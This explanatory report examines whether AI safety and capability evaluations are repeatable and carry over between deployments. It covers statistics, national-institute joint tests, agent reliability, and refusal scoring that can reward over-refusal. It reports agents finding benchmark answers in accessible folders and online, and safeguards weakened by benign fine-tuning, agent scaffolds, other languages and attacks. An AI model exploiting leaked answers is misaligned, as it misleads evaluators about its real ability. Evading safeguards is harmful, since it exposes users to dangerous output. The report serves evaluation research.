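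Refusals have a large effect on safety scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks for the UK's AI Security Institute. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. A model can therefore move up some safety rankings by refusing more requests, even if it is no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

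The Chinese standard limits refusals of harmless questions to 5%, or 15 of the minimum sample of 300. The questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a service can't pass if it avoids every sensitive subject. The provider still decides which questions about these subjects are harmless.

Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score, with more weight on the refusals. The weights can determine which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 93% and answers 97%. With equal weights, the second model scores higher, at 95 to 89.5. If refusals count three times as much, the first scores higher, at 94.25 to 94. A company that makes a chatbot for children might reasonably choose the first model, but a hospital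 whose doctors need to ask about overdoses would probably be better off with the second.

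## Whether a repeated test of the same system gives the same result

Two assessors can agree on what counts as an error, use the same grader and still report different error rates for the same system. Suppose a bank tests its customer assistant twice without changing the model version, instructions or documents. The agreement between the results is called repeatability if the same assessor runs both tests, and reproducibility if a different assessor runs the second.

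### Randomness in the answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one of those words. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely word. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

The answers can still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A company that runs a model for many customers processes their requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the calculations. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely,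 it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding and batch size among the reasons why results vary even at temperature zero.

The choice of provider can make a larger difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) warns in its best-practice document of July 2026 that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may store the model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run. Two assessors who use different providers may therefore test different systems without knowing it. Repeating the test with the same provider won't reveal this difference, so NAAIMES advises assessors to compare their early results with published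 scores and investigate any large gap.

The effect of temperatures above zero depends on the model. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by several national AI institutes. South Korea's institute tested one agent five times at each of eleven temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in how often it behaved safely. In a separate set of hacking tasks, one model's average score fell by about 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest, while another model's score changed much less. The testers had also restricted the second model's choice of unlikely words in other ways, which may explain the difference.

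An assessor could set the temperature to zero to make a test more repeatable. But if the bank's assistant normally runs at 0.7, the test would measure a slightly different assistant from the one customers use. Running the test several times at the real setting is usually better.

### How many runs, and how many questions

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 200 questions. The assistant has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 50% chance for each of the other 100, so its average accuracy is 70%. A single run might give 67% or 73%.

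The uncertainty of a test result depends on what the bank wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the test. The bank needs benchmark accuracy to find out whether a vendor's update has made the assistant worse at a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy to estimate how well the assistant will answer other questions of the same kind.

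The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured result and the true one, is different for each:

benchmark accuracy: √(W / nK)

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. W is the average variance within a question, which arises because the assistant's answers to the same question vary between runs. If the assistant gets a question right with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), or 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.25 for the harder ones, so W is 0.17. B is the variance between questions. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 are each 0.2 away from the average, so B is 0.2², or 0.04.

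| Runs of the 200 questions | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

If two assessors each run the same 200 questions once, their results can easily differ by eight percentage points through chance alone. With five runs each, the difference should be less than four points about 95% of the time.

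Repeating the same 200 questions can't reduce the standard error for all questions of this kind below 1.4 points, because extra runs provide no information about questions the bank didn't ask. Asking 200 questions five times gives a standard error of 1.9 points, while asking 1,000 different questions once produces the same number of answers with a standard error of 1.4. The bank may still prefer to repeat the old questions, since someone has to write and check new ones.

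Many assessors calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, which gives 3.2 points for a single run. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. An assessor with only one run can't calculate the smaller standard error for benchmark accuracy, because they can't tell whether a wrong answer was due to a hard question or to chance. Treating five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent answers is the opposite mistake. It gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.9, so the bank would be too confident about how the assistant will handle new questions.

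### NIST's test of 22 models

Keller and colleagues also tested 22 language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. They analysed the results with *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard method in other fields that few AI assessors use. A simple version looks like this:

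log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance that a given language model answers a given question correctly. It is about 73% when the model's ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 1, and about 27% when it falls short by 1. The method treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population, so it can be used to estimate generalized accuracy. When many language models answer the same questions, their combined results also help show how hard each question is.

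The accuracy estimates were similar to ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A bank that chose the higher-scoring model in such a pair might be choosing the one that happened to suit the benchmark's questions.

The method can also show whether an assessor needs more runs or more questions. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. In the part about small tables of data, the models' results on each question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others, so adding questions would help most. In the part about whether logical arguments are valid, the questions were closer in difficulty but the results on each one were less consistent, so more runs would help most.

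The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, only some of which the assessor can check. Even the ordinary formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the test questions are like a random sample of the questions that matter. The scripted prompts for ARIA's meal planner were not, because they were all about one holiday barbecue. No formula can correct for that, and a very small standard error would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

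### Whether more accurate models are more consistent

If newer models gave more consistent answers, assessors would gradually need fewer runs. Rabanser and colleagues used agents to study whether newer models are more consistent. By March 2026 they had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Their final paper covers 15 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

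The study had agents attempt each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so some of the variation in those models' results may come from random sampling.

The twelve measures of reliability fall into four groups:

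- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same outcome each time, takes similar steps in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

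The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because rare disasters could be hidden in a good average.

For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An error in an earlier version of the paper gave a score of zero to any task whose attempts didn't all have the same result. Four readers noticed it independently, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and the researchers corrected it.

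Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. The newest models in the study were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the trend may have changed.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the reliability scores had little room to rise. The least accurate agent, which completed 17% of its tasks, already scored 0.92 for robustness. It also scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than an agent that completed 71%, because failing every time counts as consistent. The bank therefore needs to look at consistency and accuracy together. Consistency also depends on the tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores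 of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

Still, the results are good evidence that a bank shouldn't reduce the number of test runs just because it has bought a more accurate model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

### When national institutes ran the same tests

The most direct evidence on reproducibility comes from government AI institutes that ran the same tests and compared their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, reports that the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Their scores still differed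 by more than five percentage points.

The teams shared their code and logs to find out why their scores differed. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the text's length. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the program cuts the text off too early or looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. Nobody disagreed about the right answers, and most of the original gap came from the test software.

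In a reading comprehension test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7. Each score correctly describes the model with that prompt. The US score is the best estimate of what the model can do with careful instructions, but it is too high for a company that plans to use simple ones. The bank can avoid having to choose between such scores by testing its assistant with the instructions it actually uses.

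The bank's customers will still word their questions differently. When Rabanser and colleagues had another model reword the tasks without changing their meaning, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. At 76%, an agent that solved 70% of the original tasks would solve 53% of the reworded ones.

The institutes' next exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). After feedback from that exercise, the institutes kept the automatic graders' verdicts separate from the human annotators' sheets in the following one, so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the annotators.

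Seah and colleagues describe that third exercise, which tested agents. One part examined whether two agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. It had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, but the main results come from a single run per agent and language. The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average. A pass rate near 46% on 156 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points, so some of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

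The report also gives two pass rates for the same agent in English, 57.1% from Canada's team and 60% from France's, and doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that annotators could mark a task "NA" when they couldn't judge it. If they passed 89 tasks and marked eight as NA, the pass rate would be 57% of all 156 tasks but 60% of the 148 they judged.

In the other part, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical analysis. This suggests that not every small choice matters, but the institutes could easily have missed moderate effects because they tested only two models and the confidence intervals were wide.

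The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, roughly as the formula predicts. In the bank's example, going from one run to five reduces the standard error for the fixed questions by 1.6 points, but going from five to ten reduces it by only another 0.4.

### Faults in the test itself

Repeating a test doesn't correct faults in the test itself. In one of the hacking tasks, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. For the two models, 13% and 40% of failed attempts showed signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file or a service that didn't respond. The institutes don't attribute all of these failures to the environment, because a more capable model might have worked around the problems.

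Faults can also raise scores. Princeton's researchers found that agents could get the answers to GAIA in three ways. The answers were in a folder the agents could open, the file names revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were online. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing their final results. They also fixed a problem with missing software that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file.

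The answer key may also be wrong. An earlier study found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose and their confidence matched their results more closely, because correct work no longer counted as wrong.

Even without any faults, the result for an agent depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark with a different scaffold, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors. They then declared the benchmark solved. If a bank has built its own agent, the scaffold is part of the system and should stay the same in every test. An assessor who tests only the underlying model has to choose a scaffold, and another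 assessor may choose a better one.

### How hard the testers try

In red teaming, the result also depends on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose an attack on the bank's assistant works once in every 100 attempts. A team that tries it 20 times has an 18% chance of seeing it work at least once, while a team that tries it 500 times has a 99% chance. One team could accurately report that the attack never worked in its tests, and the other that it did.

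The choice of summary statistic can affect the result just as much. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and gets five attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. The first measure suits attacks, because an attacker can keep trying, while the second is more relevant to a service that customers rely on. In one benchmark from the institutes' hacking tests, the choice would have mattered for about half of the 79 tasks. Over ten attempts, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other model did so for 39.

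There is little direct evidence on how human effort affects red teaming, but the institutes did study computing effort. They limited each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and raised the limit to 5 million in some runs. They also calculated how many attempts would have succeeded under smaller limits, and found that success rates mostly stopped rising before 1 million tokens. One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit hardly helped.

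An assessor can use the same approach to decide when to stop, increasing the effort until the result no longer changes much. But that plateau applies only to the models and tasks tested, and a stronger model might make better use of a larger allowance. A plateau is even harder to find with human testers, because a team may find nothing for three weeks and then think of a new attack that every later team can use in minutes.

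### What the standards ask for

In February 2026, NAAIMES members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They left open how much information assessors should share. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has since argued for being open about methods while withholding dangerous material ("selective disclosure").

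NIST's main guidance on running such tests is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document on automated benchmarks. NIST released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft groups its practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, and there is no sign of a final version.

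NAAIMES based much of its document on that draft and wrote it for outside assessors. It advises them to run each question several times and report the uncertainty. They should also keep complete logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings, since someone else may be unable to interpret the logs without these details. Assessors should always grade different models the same way, but they may give each model a different prompt if they want to find out how well it can perform.

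An assessor who keeps improving a prompt may end up with one that suits only the questions in the test. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions to develop the prompt and settings, and saving the rest for the final result. This makes the result fairer but less precise. If the bank used 150 of its 200 questions for development, the standard error for all questions of that kind would rise from 3.2 to 6.5 points with one run. With five runs, it would still be 3.8 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and the bank could use far fewer questions for development, especially if it has already settled the assistant's instructions.

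The ISO/IEC 42119 series applies established software testing methods to AI. In Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, ISO (2025) tells testers to choose their methods according to the system's risks. In January 2026, Part 3, on verification and validation, was still a draft and Part 7, on red teaming, was under development, according to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). ISO states that the planned scope of Part 7 includes how to plan and carry out a red-teaming exercise. Another part, on generative systems that respond to prompts, would be the most relevant to a chat assistant. NAAIMES excluded red teaming from its document, so guidance is least settled for red teaming, the kind of test whose results depend most on the testers.

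In July 2026, NIST launched a programme to test models itself with common data, measures and scoring. Developers can't see the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Because a single tester uses the same software for every model, the programme avoids the problem that the three institutes had with GSM8K. But as with AILuminate's secret prompts, outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to trust NIST to find its own mistakes.

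### Whether repeated runs should be compulsory

In their comment on the NIST draft, the Princeton researchers object that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be "a fundamental protocol requirement rather than an optional parameter". They argue that two agents may both complete 70% of their tasks, but one may fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different ones each time. Only the first agent's owner knows which tasks to send to a person instead. The researchers also want NIST to ask for tests with reworded instructions and simulated faults, and to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability.

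NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, and there is no sign of a public reply. The closest thing to one is the NAAIMES document, which recommends repeated runs but lets assessors weigh them against their budget. It also refers people who test agents to Rabanser and colleagues' paper.

Both positions make sense for different purposes. The bank will usually learn more about the assistant's average error rate by asking a new question than by repeating an old one. But it has to repeat questions to find out whether two customers who ask the same thing will get the same answer. The bank could do both by asking 1,000 questions once and then asking 50 of them four more times. That adds 200 answers, or 20%, which is a reasonable minimum for a system that handles customers' money. The case for repeating every important task is much stronger for an agent that acts without human approval.

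### What repetition and reporting can remove

An assessor can almost eliminate the effect of random sampling and small computing differences on the average score by running the test enough times, but this doesn't make the assistant more consistent. A customer who asks about a fee still gets a single answer, which may be wrong.

When assessors record their prompts, settings, scaffolds and scoring software, others can copy them, which can remove most of the variation they cause. The GSM8K scores moved much closer together once the teams had shared their code and logs. But if the test is faulty, assessors who copy it will get the same wrong result, so someone also has to read the transcripts, particularly those of the failures.

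Adding questions to a test reduces the error from the choice of questions, as long as the new ones resemble the questions that matter. Red teaming is harder to standardise because a second team can't reproduce the first team's ideas without being told them, and being told them means it no longer independently checks what the first team missed. A team can still report its hours, methods and number of attempts so that readers can judge how hard it tried.

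Even with records of a test, the bank can't repeat it if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model. The bank may then have only the logs, which another assessor can use to check the grading.

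## Whether an assessment carries over to another deployment

Assessments are expensive, so many organisations would like to reuse someone else's. Suppose a vendor's assistant gave wrong answers in 2% of test conversations at one bank. A second bank plans to use the same model with its own instructions and documents, and wants to know whether to expect the same error rate.

### Predictive models transfer badly too

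More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which sells a predictive model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such a model by its *discrimination*, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Discrimination is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured 0.63 among 27,697 of the university's patients. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

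Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset from when a doctor intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's. But results also varied between hospitals, with outside tests of the model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

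The second version of Epic's sepsis model lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports discrimination of 0.82 to 0.92 in a test on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. But the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. If the first system had used a threshold of 37, it would have missed many more patients.

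Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody can validate a clinical model once and for all, because even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee good results in another. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average discrimination was 0.77, but in a new group it could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.87.

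Predictive models can transfer poorly too. The larger difference between them and generative models is what a hospital can do about it. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland, and the error grew between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, it predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, but 2.8% did. It still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital with records of the predictions and deaths could correct the average by multiplying each prediction by 2.8/7.6, or about 0.37.

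Local outcomes are also an imperfect guide. Van Calster and colleagues point out that doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. But the hospital still has a record of who fell ill, whereas the second bank has no record of which answers were wrong, so it may not notice that its assistant's error rate is 6% instead of 2%.

### Instructions, documents and further training

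Deployers usually change the instructions first. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of instruction. A refusal rate combines how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones with how readily it refuses in general, and they separated the two.

Instructions affected a model's willingness to refuse more than its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. After accounting for the other factors, the type of instruction explained about 29% of the remaining variation in willingness, but only 8% in ability. Every model refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. A model of typical ability would refuse roughly 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the first type of instruction, and 74% and 4% under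 the second. A published refusal rate may therefore not apply to a bank that writes its own instructions, but a finding that one model distinguishes requests better than another is more likely to carry over. The evidence comes mainly from ten open models, because the three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

Retrieved documents can have a much larger effect. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to read. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of them correctly on its own and 41.3% when one of the articles contained the answer. On a separate set of harmless questions, articles containing the answer raised its accuracy from 4.5% to 87.8%. An assessor who tested only accuracy would therefore have recommended adding the articles, even though they also made the model less safe.

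The documents also changed the models' safety ranking. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five models without any documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer, although the two safest models remained first and second.

Studies disagree about the effect of harmless documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% even when every retrieved document was safe. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, articles on the same topic that lacked the answer made little difference to most models. A bank whose documents describe how fraudsters operate probably has more reason to retest than one whose documents cover only fees.

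Some deployers also *fine-tune* a model, meaning they train it further on examples from their own field. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe. The most extreme result came from *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where training on harmless but specially selected recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get past the safeguards from single digits to as much as 87%.

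Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school maths problems gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one benchmark and more on another, so a vendor could accurately report either result.

### Tools and filters

A model may also behave differently once it has tools and software to manage its steps. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested models both on their own and inside five science agents, making each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests. Inside the five agents, it did so for 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72%.

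The requests and the model were identical, so the agents' software caused most of these differences, though Lee and colleagues don't know which part of it was responsible. The newer GPT-6-Luna was no worse in any of the agents than on its own when the requests were direct, but deliberate attacks still succeeded more often against the agents. In another comparison, *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% in a chatbot to 3% in an agent built on the same model.

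A deployer may add a filter to catch what the model lets through, but the filter's test results also have to carry over to the new deployment. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of filters for African languages, reports that the best filter scored 98.56 out of 100 in English on a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms. It warns that such scores do not carry over to languages with little training text. An assessor who saw only the English score would overestimate how much the filter protects a customer who writes in Yoruba.

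### Users, languages and versions

Deployers have less control over who uses a system, and results can differ greatly between scripted prompts and ordinary use, as they did in NIST's ARIA pilot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Evidence on whether an assessment carries over to another language depends on the model's age and quality. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with 75 harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of getting no unsafe answers to 75 independent prompts would be less than 1 in 1,000. The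 gap is therefore probably real, although the translation and grading were both automated.

The safety gap between languages has largely closed in newer models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports that, across 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in languages with little training text and 22.2% in widely used ones. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the difference was no more than one percentage point. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English. But most of this evidence concerns single questions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a study in which attempts to get harmful answers through long conversations in less common languages succeeded 42% to 71% of the time.

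Finally, the vendor may replace the model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families of models. Attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded more often with the newer GPT and Claude models (by 8% and 10%) and less often with the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (by 7% and 5%). For GPT, success rose by 18% when the request included images but fell by 4% when it was text alone, so a bank with a text-only assistant would have been slightly better off with the new version.

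The deployer may not know that the version has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

### Adjusting for a different mix of questions

Some differences between deployments need no new test. Suppose an assistant answers 2% of policy questions wrongly and 20% of questions about rare facts. If 95% of a bank's questions are about policy and 5% about rare facts, the expected error rate is

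0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

At another bank, where the two kinds are equally common, it is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The second bank can calculate this from the first bank's results and a count of its own customers' questions. It should also calculate the uncertainty. If the 20% came from 10 wrong answers to 50 questions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. This hardly matters to the first bank, whose overall rate would lie between about 2.5% and 3.5%. The second bank's overall rate could lie between about 6.6% and 17.5%, so it would need more test questions about rare facts before it could rely on the estimate.

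The method works only if the error rate for each kind of question stays the same, which is unlikely in several situations. The questions within a category may differ between the banks, for example if "rare facts" means old mortgage rules at one and foreign tax treaties at the other. Customers may ask the same things less clearly. Some of the second bank's questions may belong to a category that the first bank never tested. Most seriously, the second bank may have changed the system. Lee and colleagues made the same 50 requests every time, so the mix of requests didn't change, yet the rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to as high as 72%.

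Evidence from predictive models suggests that the adjustment often explains only part of a difference. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of heart disease in which median discrimination fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new data. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised it to 0.68, so the mix accounted for about a third of the fall.

For open-ended conversations, the bank must also justify its choice of categories and shares. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average guarantees nothing about a particular use unless someone can show why the test questions represent future ones. A bank can partly show this by sorting a random sample of real conversations into its categories every month, but before it launches its assistant, it has to guess.

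### Attempts to make results portable

NIST's blind-test programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026. Some participants provide a task and data that nobody else can see, and others provide models for NIST to test. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and with results from a single model. NIST aims to have hundreds of tasks and datasets eventually, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026).

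Keeping the test data hidden makes the scores more trustworthy, but does not necessarily make them apply more widely. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks", though some generalisation might become possible once there are many more datasets and tasks. The programme could be more useful to organisations that submit their own data. A hospital could find out how several leading models perform on its own records, although it would still have to test the tool it built around the model it chose.

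Shared test sets such as AILuminate make models easier to compare, which may be all a buyer choosing between two vendors needs. The error rates can change in the buyer's deployment as long as the better model stays better. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a benchmark by how well its ranking of models correlates with their ranking on new cases. The easiest way to check this is to split one benchmark in two and compare the rankings from each half. A benchmark that fails even this test is useless for choosing a system, but passing proves little because the questions in both halves came from the same source.

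Deployers can also reuse a developer's evidence, as long as they know which model it describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions to ask about a provider, such as whether its published safety report names the exact version it tested, whether outsiders can match that version to the one customers use, and whether the provider repeats its tests after an update. If the answer to any of these is no, a bank using the provider's model may be relying on evidence about a different version.

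Sound results can mislead when someone combines them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) uses the example of lawyers who review a model's drafts. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 drafts and the lawyers catch 80% of them, so two remain. Now suppose a better model makes only five mistakes, but they are harder to spot and the lawyers catch only 60%. Two still remain. A law firm that assumed the lawyers would still catch 80% might expect only one, so it has to measure the model's mistakes and the lawyers' review together.

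Insurers have a financial reason to work out whether results carry over, since they must price cover for systems they didn't build. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers, however, sell cover specifically for AI failures. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London began doing so in 2025 through Armilla, a start-up that assesses each system first. This suggests that they trust individual assessments more than a general rate.

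The exclusions are weak evidence that nobody can estimate the risk of a single deployment. An insurer may be able to price one chat assistant and still avoid insuring 5,000 of them, because a faulty update to their shared model could produce 5,000 claims at once.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt designed to get around them, and so supports continuous monitoring of AI systems. It builds on Kurt Gödel's discovery that no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

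The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is narrower and concerns a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. Vassilev shows that for any such checker, there is a forbidden prompt about which it can never verify the true statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*", where *n* is a large number.

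There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only a limited number of programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of some prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, someone could write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs the matching prompt. For large *n*, this program would be shorter than *n*, because it contains *n* only once and a large number takes few digits to write. It would then output a prompt that no program of length *n* or less can output, which is a contradiction.

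Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any set of guardrails. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would also stop ordinary requests. To support Vassilev's conclusion, the proof would have to show that any filter that lets ordinary requests through must also let some harmful ones through.

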